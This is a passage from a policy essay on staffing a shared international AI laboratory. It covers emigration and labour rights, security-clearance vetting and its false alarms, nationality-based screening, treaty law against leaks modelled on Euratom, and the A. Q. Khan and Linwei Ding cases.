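Most potential members could not copy the Chinese measures. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. States may limit this right where national security requires it, but the UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 1999 that they may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), after Russia refused a passport for foreign travel to a man who had once worked on rocket technology for a state company. The court pointed out that he could pass on what he knew without leaving the country, as an AI engineer could by explaining a training method in an email.

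The covenant also bans forced labour. The usual definition, from a 1930 International Labour Organization convention, is work that a person has not volunteered for and does "under the menace of any penalty". Closing OpenAI's training team would not count as forced labour, because the staff could take other jobs. Threatening to cancel a researcher's passport or pension unless they joined the laboratory probably would. The ban has an exception for emergencies such as war, but a laboratory planning to operate for decades could hardly rely on it. If China joined, the other members would have to ask whether its researchers had come freely.

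EU citizens have the right to take a job in any EU country. If France joined the laboratory and Ireland did not, France could not keep a French engineer from working in Dublin just because the laboratory wanted them. France could cite public security, but it would have to show that the engineer personally posed a real and serious threat. An EU-wide ban on frontier development would largely avoid the problem, because the work would be illegal in both countries.

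The table gives a rough judgement of each duty. A court would look at the exact law and the evidence for the danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that the people who drafted its treaty are not well versed in international law.

| Duty on the state | Where it appears | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Visas and pension transfers | Common practice of international organisations | Yes |
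| Loans of staff with a right of return | Suggested by Abecassis and colleagues as contributions of talent | Yes, if the person agrees |
| Approaches to named researchers | Implied by Abecassis and colleagues | Yes, if refusal carries no penalty |
| Release from non-compete clauses | A possible addition; MAGIC imposes such clauses on leavers | Yes, perhaps with compensation |
| Closing rival projects | MAGIC, *A Narrow Path*, CIGI, Forethought | Probably, with strong evidence of danger |
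| Interviews and monitoring | *Article IX* | Interviews probably; constant tracking of whereabouts is doubtful |
| Ban on frontier work abroad | MIRI; a bargaining threat in Forethought | Probably for an exclusive laboratory, doubtful for a competing one |
| General ban on travel | Reported Chinese practice is the nearest example | No |
| Order to join the laboratory | A possible addition | No, except perhaps in a real emergency |

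The type of laboratory matters for the ban on work abroad because governments have to justify the ban as protection against a danger. If a country forbids everyone to train frontier models at home, it can reasonably forbid its citizens to do so in Dubai. If it lets companies at home train them, the ban mainly protects its laboratory from competition, and a court would be much less sympathetic.

### A researcher who declines

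Suppose Germany has joined an exclusive laboratory. Lena, a German citizen, ran training for a Berlin company until the ban closed her team. The laboratory offers her €500,000 a year, tax-free, but she declines because she does not want to work under its secrecy rules. A company in the United Arab Emirates, which has not joined, then offers her $2 million a year to run its training.

Germany cannot punish her for declining, but it can offer her a funded post in safer research, though probably not for $2 million. If it has passed a law based on Article IX, officials can interview her, ask about the offer and warn her that German law also forbids the work abroad. They cannot take her passport just because she knows how to train a large model. If they found that she had copied her old company's weights, they could have her arrested, as they could anyone else.

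Once she is in the Emirates, Germany can charge her with illegal research but cannot arrest her. It could ask the Emirates to extradite her, but a government that wants its own frontier model has little reason to agree. She would still risk arrest whenever she visited her parents in Germany or changed planes in another member state. For someone with family in Europe, that risk might outweigh the higher salary. If a friend from her team moved with her and had an Indian passport, Germany would find the friend harder to prosecute, because it could not rely on citizenship to apply its law to work done abroad. If India had not joined either, the friend could go home without much risk.

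Lena could also take a post that looked legal, such as building models to read medical scans, and advise the frontier team over lunch. Germany would have little chance of discovering this. Her advice would be less useful if the company could not buy enough chips for a large training run, and export controls can limit its chip purchases without anyone having to monitor her.

If Germany had joined a competing laboratory instead, the same work would be legal in Berlin, and the researcher could leave without breaking any ban. Germany could ask her what would change her mind, and the laboratory could improve its offer if she wanted more money or more freedom to publish.

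## Vetting staff from many countries

A researcher who accepts the laboratory's offer will usually have to pass a security check before seeing anything sensitive. National governments already run such checks on millions of people. The United States publishes enough information about its checks to show how long new staff might wait.

### The steps and how long they take

An applicant for an American security clearance, a formal decision that a person may see secret information, first fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators then check police and financial records. For higher clearances they also interview the applicant, relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours, and some agencies add a polygraph test. An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against published guidelines and decides. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment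 site for people with clearances, reported these average times for defence contractors' staff in September 2026:

| Step | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The decision takes longer than the investigation, so hiring more investigators would remove less than half of the delay.

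Some official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports government-wide figures this way in its progress report *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, giving 92 days for Secret clearances and 205 for Top Secret. The two sets of figures cover different groups, so part of the gap may have other causes. An AI researcher who has lived in three countries and has co-authors in ten would probably be one of the slow cases. LawAI, a legal research institute, says in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more.

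Security clearances cost little compared with the salaries paid while staff wait for them. LawAI puts the cost of a first Top Secret clearance at a little over $5,000, so clearing 3,000 people would cost around $15 million, a tiny part of the €4.5 billion that Juijn and colleagues set aside for staff. If the laboratory paid someone €500,000 a year during a 243-day wait, it would spend about €333,000 before that person could do any secret work. It could delay the start date instead, but few people with an offer from Anthropic will wait eight months for another job.

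American agencies often shorten the wait with a preliminary decision, based on the application form, fingerprints and a few of the most useful records. About 80 per cent of new staff can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, though only about half of the agencies supplied data. Experts told LawAI that this can save several months, but that some agencies restrict new staff so tightly in the meantime that they can do little useful work. Such restrictions would matter less at CERN for AI, where newcomers could start on its open research.

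### Obstacles for AI experts

Citizenship is probably the largest obstacle. Only American citizens can hold an American clearance, although foreigners can sometimes get limited access in other ways. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are now citizens, but a citizens-only system would still exclude many of the people a laboratory wants.

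Past drug use disqualifies some candidates and discourages others from applying, especially around San Francisco. Most American states now permit some use of marijuana. Some federal agencies accept almost no past drug use, while others overlook it after a few years. The member countries of a shared laboratory also have different drug laws, so the laboratory would need one rule for everyone.

LawAI reports that even within one government, people who move between agencies may wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept their clearance. Transfers within the Pentagon take about two days on average, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Transfers can evidently be quick when one organisation sets the standard and keeps the records, but twenty governments would not have one organisation doing both.

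LawAI's main concern is a sudden crisis, and it recommends clearing experts in advance while they keep their ordinary jobs. The founders of a laboratory could likewise clear at least the scientists they most want during the years they spend negotiating. If the project collapsed, they would have wasted a few thousand dollars per person.

### Monitoring after the decision

The United States used to repeat its investigations every few years but now mostly uses continuous vetting, in which software searches criminal, financial and other records and alerts officials to anything new. The backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can keep people from moving to a new project even while they keep working in a trusted position.

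Record checks cannot detect an insider who has left no record. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the National Security Agency watched its staff for unusual behaviour, ran independent audits and required two people to approve high-risk tasks.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a recording device behind a television while searching a conference room where executives discussed confidential research. The FBI later arrested an engineer accused of planting it, a Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI in 2025 after five years at Meta. The FBI says he had used a workplace tool to look up where executives met (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). If the charge is true, closer monitoring of such lookups might have caught him sooner. OpenAI says it has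 no indication that he took model weights or source code.

### How many researchers come from China

Vetting is hardest when an applicant's home country is both a rival and a major source of talent. AI Frontiers warns that a secret American project might be unable to complete checks on many of the people it wanted, because nearly 50 per cent of top-tier researchers come from China. The figure is from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which found that 47 per cent of researchers with papers at the December 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing The Economist, puts the share at half for the 2025 conference.

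The count is still roughly right, but it overstates the problem for a laboratory outside China. It is based on where people took their first degrees, and someone who studied in Beijing may now be a Canadian citizen. It also covers only people who publish, while the companies' training teams keep much of their work secret.

By City AM's figures, nearly 70 per cent of top researchers with a first degree from China have stayed there, and around 37 per cent of the world's top researchers work in China. If half of all top researchers began in China and 30 per cent of that half left, those who left are 15 per cent of the total and would make up about 24 per cent of the researchers outside China (15 ÷ 63). *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives a similar figure for 2019, when 27 per cent of top-tier researchers at American institutions had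 first studied in China. At a 24 per cent share, a laboratory of 3,000 would employ about 700 such researchers, too many to do without or to treat as exceptions.

### Accepting another state's clearance

Under NATO's agreement on the security of information, each member state vets its own nationals, and the others rely on the result. This is convenient because a person's home state can most easily check their police and tax records, and no government has to open its files to another. But one member's careless checks can expose secrets that all the members share. If a laboratory used this system but hired more widely than NATO does, nobody would be responsible for vetting an Indian or Chinese citizen.

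The Manhattan Project relied on British clearances in much the same way, and so admitted the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, recruited him for Britain's atomic bomb project. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) reports that the security service, MI5, had information from Germany about his party membership. Fuchs got his clearance anyway, with Peierls vouching for him. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) explains that Britain would have refused scientists with communist sympathies in peacetime but put winning the war first.

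When Fuchs went to America in 1943, British officials assured General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that their security service had cleared everyone in the group. Groves never asked the FBI to investigate any of them, and he did not know about the doubts behind the British clearance. When Fuchs visited again in 1947, the American Atomic Energy Commission approved him in about two weeks through an exchange of letters. It accepted British and Canadian clearances because those countries accepted American ones.

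Fuchs gave the Soviet Union technical information about the design of the atomic bomb. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, this information, together with material from other sources, helped Soviet scientists make what was in effect a copy of the American design. Later checks in Britain missed him too. MI5 watched him for several months in 1947, but he had temporarily broken off contact with his handlers. In 1949 it intercepted his letters and phone calls and again found nothing incriminating. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950.

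American investigators might also have cleared him, since wartime pressure affected both countries, but they could have judged the evidence themselves. After the arrest, Britain responded with "positive vetting", a more intrusive check on people in atomic work. The FBI suggested that a foreign government clearing someone for American atomic work should send a written report, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire for the FBI. Members of a shared laboratory could agree to the same exchange.

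### A common vetting office

The laboratory could employ its own investigators and apply one standard to every applicant, including those from non-member countries. This would make it harder for a government to clear a doubtful candidate to fill its share of posts.

A new vetting office would have no police or intelligence files, so it would have to ask national services, which guard their sources closely. Britain could not use deciphered Soviet messages against Klaus Fuchs in court because the codebreaking was too secret. A service with similar evidence today might simply tell the office not to hire someone. The office would then have to either reject the candidate without knowing why or ignore a warning that could be correct. A government could also use unexplained objections to keep out its political opponents.

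Splitting the vetting between the home state and the common office looks more practical than leaving it all to either one. The home state would check its records and send a summary that included any doubts, and the common office would interview the applicant and decide. For applicants from non-member states, the country where they had lived longest could check its records, although it would know less about their early life. This would be slower than NATO's system, but it would have given Groves information he could question.

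### What a fairly good check does to innocent people

Any of these arrangements will make mistakes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the laboratory has 3,000 staff, of whom 5 are insiders working for someone else. A check that catches 80 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 4 of the insiders and about 150 innocent people. Fewer than 3 per cent of those flagged would be guilty.

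Innocent people outnumber insiders by about 600 to 1, so even a check with a small error rate flags far more innocent people than insiders. If the laboratory dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose 5 per cent of its staff and still employ one insider. It would do better to investigate them further. If a second check cleared 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged but also cleared one of the 4 flagged insiders, 15 innocent people and 3 insiders would remain under suspicion. This would be much fairer, but two insiders would now be at work.

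False alarms would probably be spread unevenly, because checks look for foreign contacts. Suppose 700 of the innocent staff studied in China, and the check wrongly flags 12 per cent of them and 3 per cent of the others. The total is still about 150 false alarms, but 84 of them involve people who studied in China. Innocent staff who studied there are therefore four times as likely to be flagged as their other innocent colleagues. Potential recruits will hear about this from friends, and those with other offers may not apply.

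The laboratory should therefore keep any concern that vetting raises confidential, and let the person respond before anyone makes a decision. California requires employers who commission certain background reports to offer job candidates a copy. Just Security quotes a specialist in economic espionage who told a Senate committee that such rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the secret parts of the assessment on the candidate's behalf, as special advocates do in some British court cases.

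### The dispute over nationality

Governments could reduce the number of difficult cases by excluding certain nationalities. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its most advanced models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. An intergovernmental laboratory could not copy this rule, because every member's citizens are foreigners to the other members. It would need a list of excluded countries, and China would be the obvious candidate unless it joined.

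Opponents of exclusion argue that it would lose more in talent than it gained in secrecy. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only 10 were at Chinese ones. In the meantime, suspicion had made life harder for many Chinese scientists. Several prominent prosecutions had collapsed, and in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the government. China would welcome those who left. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, although the headline suggests that these have had limited success with foreigners.

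The atomic spies also show that nationality is a poor test. Fuchs became a British citizen in 1942, so a rule based on citizenship would have admitted him. It would also have admitted Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, and Harry Gold, the American who collected Fuchs's information. A ban on German-born scientists would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have excluded Peierls, a key figure in early atomic research. MI5 intercepted Peierls's post for months in 1947 and found nothing of interest.

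Security officials reply that admitting the wrong person is a more serious mistake than rejecting a trustworthy one, because a rejected applicant can work elsewhere but nobody can take back a leaked method. Michael Serpell, an MI5 officer, wrote in 1946 that however useful a refugee scientist might be, "his possible danger to security" would be treated as a main concern. Henry Arnold, the security officer at Britain's atomic research centre, distrusted foreign-born scientists in general, and he was right to raise concerns about Fuchs that year. Officials still stress nationality. After the OpenAI arrest, the US Attorney General described the case as an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

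The officials' best argument is that a foreign government can threaten the relatives of someone who is entirely loyal to the laboratory. A background check will find no wrongdoing because none has happened yet. Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. But the risk to relatives is a reason to ask about family and contacts, since a German citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose close family all live in Toronto. Nationality is therefore only a rough guide to this danger, though it is much quicker to check.

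### Graded access

American companies that handle sensitive technology have long employed foreigners under technology control plans. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A control plan sets out who may see what, and includes physical and computer security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks.

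Just Security proposes adapting these plans to AI companies, with stricter vetting for more dangerous access:

- For most staff, the employer would check immigration status and official lists of restricted people.
- People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, business ties and regular contacts in certain countries.
- The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a government clearance, with continuous vetting.

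The employer would also record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce restricted information that no one has stored in a file.

Some limits based on nationality remain even with control plans. Some work would still need an export licence for each Chinese employee, and the policy under American arms-export rules is to refuse such licences. Just Security therefore predicts that companies will keep Chinese citizens out of certain weapons-related tests, though not away from models in general. A shared laboratory would face the same restrictions if it worked in the United States or used controlled American technology.

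Grading also reduces the number of false alarms. If only 300 of the 3,000 staff needed the strictest check, and it wrongly flagged 5 per cent as before, about 15 innocent people would be flagged instead of 150. But if the 5 insiders were spread evenly across the staff, that group would most likely include one of them or none. The laboratory would accept that most insiders might get in, and rely on access limits to restrict what they could take.

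Limiting the strictest check to staff with access to the weights is a reasonable way to protect the weights. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory does not require direct access to the full model's weights. This approach protects algorithmic insights less well, because researchers have to know the methods they are developing. One of the documents that Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union was a paper he had written himself. If the laboratory also gave the strictest check to everyone who worked on training methods, the group might grow from 300 to 1,000, and the number of innocent people flagged from 15 to about 50.

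## Writing the law against leaks

Vetting misses some insiders who would leak secrets, so the laboratory also needs a law that punishes leaking. It could not enforce such a law alone. Like CERN, an AI laboratory founded by treaty could dismiss staff but would have no police, prosecutors or criminal court.

### Gaps between national laws

Suppose an Italian engineer at a laboratory in France explains an unpublished training method to a friend over dinner in Geneva. The laboratory can fire the engineer. France's law on defence secrets would apply only if an international agreement had extended it to the laboratory's information. If Switzerland had not joined the laboratory, the conversation might not be a crime there. The engineer might also claim immunity, since treaties usually exempt international staff from national courts for what they do in their official role.

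Trade-secret law fills some of these gaps, but it varies between countries. A 2016 EU directive lets the owners of trade secrets sue and leaves criminal penalties to each member state. In Germany the maximum is three years in prison, or five in serious cases. English law has no general offence of stealing a trade secret. The UK's National Security Act 2023 made it a crime with a maximum of 14 years in prison, but only in cases that involve a foreign power. An engineer who sold the method to a private British start-up might face only a lawsuit, unless they had also committed fraud or broken into a computer. In the United States, the ordinary offence of trade-secret theft covers only secrets related to a product or service meant for commerce, so it might not cover research at a laboratory that never sold anything.

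Extradition is also uncertain, because many countries do not hand over their own citizens and courts often treat espionage as a political offence, which extradition treaties exempt. A treaty can deal with both problems by defining the offence and requiring every member to make it a crime and to either extradite suspects or prosecute them at home. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material does this for stolen uranium and plutonium, and a 2005 amendment stops states from refusing extradition because the offence is political. No comparable treaty covers stolen AI models or methods.

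### What the proposals ask of members

The MAGIC proposal makes the most explicit threat. Hausenloy and colleagues want its scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements "under threat of legal consequences, including imprisonment". But people cannot be imprisoned under a contract alone, and the proposal does not say which country would prosecute or under what law. Miotti adds security clearances, closed facilities and an isolated network, which would make leaks harder but would not settle who punishes leakers.

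A leak from GUARD, the laboratory in *A Narrow Path*, would encourage the "rogue development by state and non-state actors" that the plan is meant to withstand, so members would presumably need to treat leaking as a crime. CIGI's framework convention includes a way to adjudicate disputes, which would let one member complain that another had failed to protect a secret, but a body that settles disputes between states cannot replace a criminal court. In their later paper, Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat leaks mainly as an operational matter for the laboratory.

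MIRI's draft treaty puts the most explicit duties on states. Under *Article VIII*, they may not publish or share banned research and must prevent it in their territory. The notes to the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also suggest exploring whether deliberately seeking superintelligence could become a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes, but neither the United States nor China is a member. The court was also created to try atrocities, so it would be an odd place to try someone for a careless leak.

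### What is protected and who is bound

Governments have solved parts of this problem for nuclear technology. The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which founded the European Atomic Energy Community, is the closest model because its members share both the research and the duty to keep it secret.

| Law | What it protects | Whom it binds | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom Treaty (1957) | Results of the community's research that could harm a member's defence if disclosed | Staff, officials, contractors and others who learn the secret through dealings with the community, even after they leave | When the member governments unanimously release it |
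| US Atomic Energy Act (1954) | All data on nuclear weapons and on producing and using their fissile material | Anyone who has the data | When the US government declassifies it |
| US Economic Espionage Act (1996) | Information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect | Anyone who knowingly takes or receives it without permission | When it becomes generally known |

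Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this rule "born secret". It is attractive for an AI laboratory because the law applies before anyone marks a document as classified. Under a similar rule, a researcher who worked out a better training method could not legally tell a friend about it and claim that it was not yet classified.

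But the rule would be far too broad for AI if it applied to everyone. Few people design nuclear weapons outside official programs, while thousands of academics and companies work on more efficient AI training. Applying the rule only inside the laboratory would make more sense. Anything staff learned there about training methods would be secret until a reviewer released it, and outsiders could keep researching and publishing. The treaty should cover failed experiments as well as successful methods. Model weights are easier to define because they are a file the laboratory can identify.

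Euratom's test is too narrow in another way, because it covers only disclosures that could harm a member's defence. Leaking a cheaper way to train a chatbot might not harm any member's defence, but the method could be worth billions to a competitor. A laboratory that competes commercially would also need to protect secrets like this. It could reserve prison for leaks that endanger security and handle the rest through civil claims, so that an engineer who mentions a minor trick does not face the same charge as someone who sells a dangerous model.

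The laboratory could copy the Euratom Treaty's rule on who must keep secrets almost word for word. Article 194 covers people who acquire a secret through their "public or private relations" with Euratom, which is broad enough to include a cooling contractor, a finance ministry official and a scientist on loan from a university.

### Who classifies

Under Article 24 of the Euratom Treaty, the European Commission gives sensitive information a provisional security grade and sends it to the member states at once. They have three months to ask to keep the grade, change it or release the information. The strictest grade requested then applies. A 1958 regulation set four grades, from "Eura-Restricted" to "Eura-Top Secret".

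This procedure reassures cautious governments, but it would classify too much in a large laboratory. If each of 20 members independently asked for a stricter grade on 5 per cent of documents, 64 per cent of documents would end up with a stricter grade than the laboratory proposed (1 − 0.95^20). Lowering any of those grades would need a unanimous vote. Three months is also a long time for a researcher to wait to find out whether a colleague in another building may read their results.

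Another problem is that asking every member how secret something is means sending the secret to every member. MAGIC's plan to vet research before sharing it would avoid this, but governments would then have to trust the laboratory's own classification decisions. A small office of scientists from several members could decide within days and report only the subject of each decision. A member that objected could send a cleared expert to look at the details on site. Under *Article VIII*, a permanent division would also answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie. That would be useful in a laboratory too, because people break vague rules by accident and stay silent about harmless things to be safe.

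Euratom's patent rules contain a good remedy for excessive secrecy. Under Articles 25 to 27, a member state can have a patent application classified for defence reasons, but it is then responsible for compensating the applicant for any damage. An AI laboratory could adapt this by charging members for the stricter secrecy grades they request. A government that had to pay €1 million for each year it kept a method out of the open literature would probably ask less often.

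### Who prosecutes

Article 194 also obliges each member state to treat a leak of Euratom secrets as a breach of its own secrecy laws. If the Commission or another affected member asks, the state must prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction who is responsible. This solves much of the problem of the dinner in Geneva, since the engineer would face prosecution on returning to France or Italy. However, no well-known prosecution has relied on the clause, so we have to judge it mainly by its wording.

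The duty leaves each state free to set its own penalties. A leaker might get ten years in one country and a fine in the next. That difference would annoy member states, and someone planning a leak could choose to live where the penalty is lighter. The AI treaty could require each state's maximum sentence for deliberate disclosure to be at least, say, five years. It could also set an order of priority for when several states want to try the same person. The host state would usually come first, because the witnesses and the computer logs are there.

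Member states could also share a prosecutor. Since 2021 the European Public Prosecutor's Office has investigated fraud against the EU budget and prosecuted it in national courts. EU governments could extend the office's powers to leaks from a laboratory, but only by unanimous agreement, and the office would have no authority in Canada or Japan. For most of the proposed memberships, a duty on national prosecutors is more realistic.

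Any prosecutor will also have to explain to a court what the secret was. In the United States, a 1980 law allows judges to let the government replace classified evidence with a summary. The law was meant to stop defendants from escaping trial by threatening to reveal secrets. All member states of a shared laboratory would need a similar procedure. Otherwise, a state with very open courts might refuse to prosecute because the trial would do more damage than the leak.

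### Who lifts immunity

International staff have immunity so that a host government cannot arrest them to influence the organisation. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities gives officials immunity for what they do, say and write in their official capacity, even after they leave. The institution they work for must waive this immunity when doing so does not harm the EU's interests. The UN Secretary-General has a similar duty to waive immunity when the immunity would obstruct justice.

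Selling model weights is plainly not part of anyone's job. In a 2021 case about the governor of Latvia's central bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that fraud, corruption and money laundering are not official acts, so immunity does not cover them. A scientist who reveals too much while briefing a minister or giving an authorised talk is harder to judge, because the disclosure happened at work. The director may also prefer a quiet resignation to a public trial that shows how poor the laboratory's security was.

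A small panel of judges from different members could rule on each request to lift immunity, and would have to do so within, say, 30 days. The panel would ask whether there was credible evidence and whether the laboratory had authorised the disclosure, and leave guilt to the national court. The director's office would not make the decision, even if the director was the suspect. This is a better compromise than excluding secrecy offences from immunity in the treaty. Exclusion would also remove the director's conflict of interest, but a host state could then pressure a foreign scientist just by accusing them of leaking.

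### How long secrecy lasts

Nuclear weapons data can stay secret indefinitely, and some of it has remained so since the 1940s. AI methods lose their value much faster. RAND estimates that better algorithms roughly triple effective computing power each year. If a secret method cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of ten, outsiders improving at that rate would need about two years to catch up by other means (3^2.1 ≈ 10). After five years, their algorithms would be about 240 times as efficient as when they started.

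A competing laboratory could therefore release most methods automatically after three to five years unless the classifiers renewed the secrecy for a stated reason. If an effective ban slowed outside progress to a tenth of its present pace, outsiders would need about 21 years to catch up with the same tenfold advantage, so an exclusive laboratory would want to keep its methods secret for much longer.

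Weights need a different rule, because a model that can help someone design a biological weapon can still do so after a better model exists. Its weights should stay secret for as long as the danger lasts. Staff should also know in advance when their obligations end. A physicist who learned one weapon design in 1955 could keep quiet about it for life, but an AI researcher who had to keep every training method they had seen secret for life could hardly work in the field again.

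### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge secrets

The best-known leak from a multinational technology project happened despite a treaty with secrecy rules. In the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the kind used in reactors and, at higher purity, in bombs. The three governments set up a joint committee to supervise the work and agreed on common rules for classification and security. Their company, Urenco, still enriches uranium.

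In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan had clearance only for low-level secrets, but within days of starting he toured the enrichment plant at Almelo. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there translating German reports on one of the project's most advanced centrifuges. The protection of West Germany's secrets thus depended on how carefully a Dutch subcontractor supervised him.

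Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO who was friendly with Khan, saw secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's house and warned his superiors, who told him to keep quiet. The Dutch authorities grew suspicious in 1975, after Pakistani buyers began asking European firms for unusual centrifuge parts, and FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work that October. In December he left for Pakistan and did not come back. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister at the time of the case and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

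The Dutch government began a full inquiry only in 1979, after a German television report. Prosecutors could not prove the original theft, so they relied on letters Khan had sent from Pakistan asking former colleagues for more technical information. In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence of attempting to obtain secrets and sentenced him to four years. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had never properly received the summons, and prosecutors did not try again. By then he was running Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

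The Netherlands already had a law against what Khan did, but it failed because a subcontractor ignored his clearance, his employer dismissed a warning, and the authorities waited until he was beyond their reach. A duty to prosecute would have made little difference once he was in Pakistan, which was not a party to the Treaty of Almelo and regarded him as a hero. It might have helped in October 1975, if Britain or West Germany had known of the suspicions and could have demanded action. A government can't demand prosecution if it doesn't know there is a suspect, so an AI treaty should oblige members to report suspected leaks to each other promptly.

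### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

The most important trial so far over stolen AI technology involved only one company and one country's legal system, yet prosecutors got a much weaker result than they wanted. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

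According to the indictment, he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight and arrested him that March. If he had left a week earlier, there would probably have been no trial, because China does not extradite its citizens.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors cited his application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he had said he wanted to help make China's computing power internationally competitive. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for insufficient evidence, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)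 reports. Chhabria accepted that Ding had stolen trade secrets but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on his business partners, Zhisuan and the investment firm MiraclePlus, and on three entities related to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China strongly objected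 to the sanctions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

In Ding's case, much depended on his motive. Most people who leak from a shared laboratory will probably do it for money, for a better job or to impress people, and a prosecutor who has to prove that they meant to help a government will often fail. The basic offence should be deliberately disclosing a protected secret to someone who isn't permitted to have it. Intent to benefit a state could raise the maximum sentence. Careless disclosure could lead to dismissal or a fine rather than prison, since the threat of prison would discourage people from reporting their own mistakes.

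A short sentence may not deter anyone either. Someone who can earn millions of dollars from a stolen method might accept a year in prison, and the restitution Ding owes is less than Anthropic spends on its average employee in two months. But Ding's theft was clumsy and seems to have benefited nobody much, and another judge might be far harsher with someone who sold the weights of a leading model.

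### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Companies can also keep dangerous knowledge secret without a law requiring them to. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods, the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027.

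Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described new attacks on two algorithms in detail, because the attacks did not affect any system in use. The company's practice thus resembles Euratom's test, in which secrecy depends on the harm that disclosure would do. But the companies and American officials applied the test privately, and nobody else could appeal.

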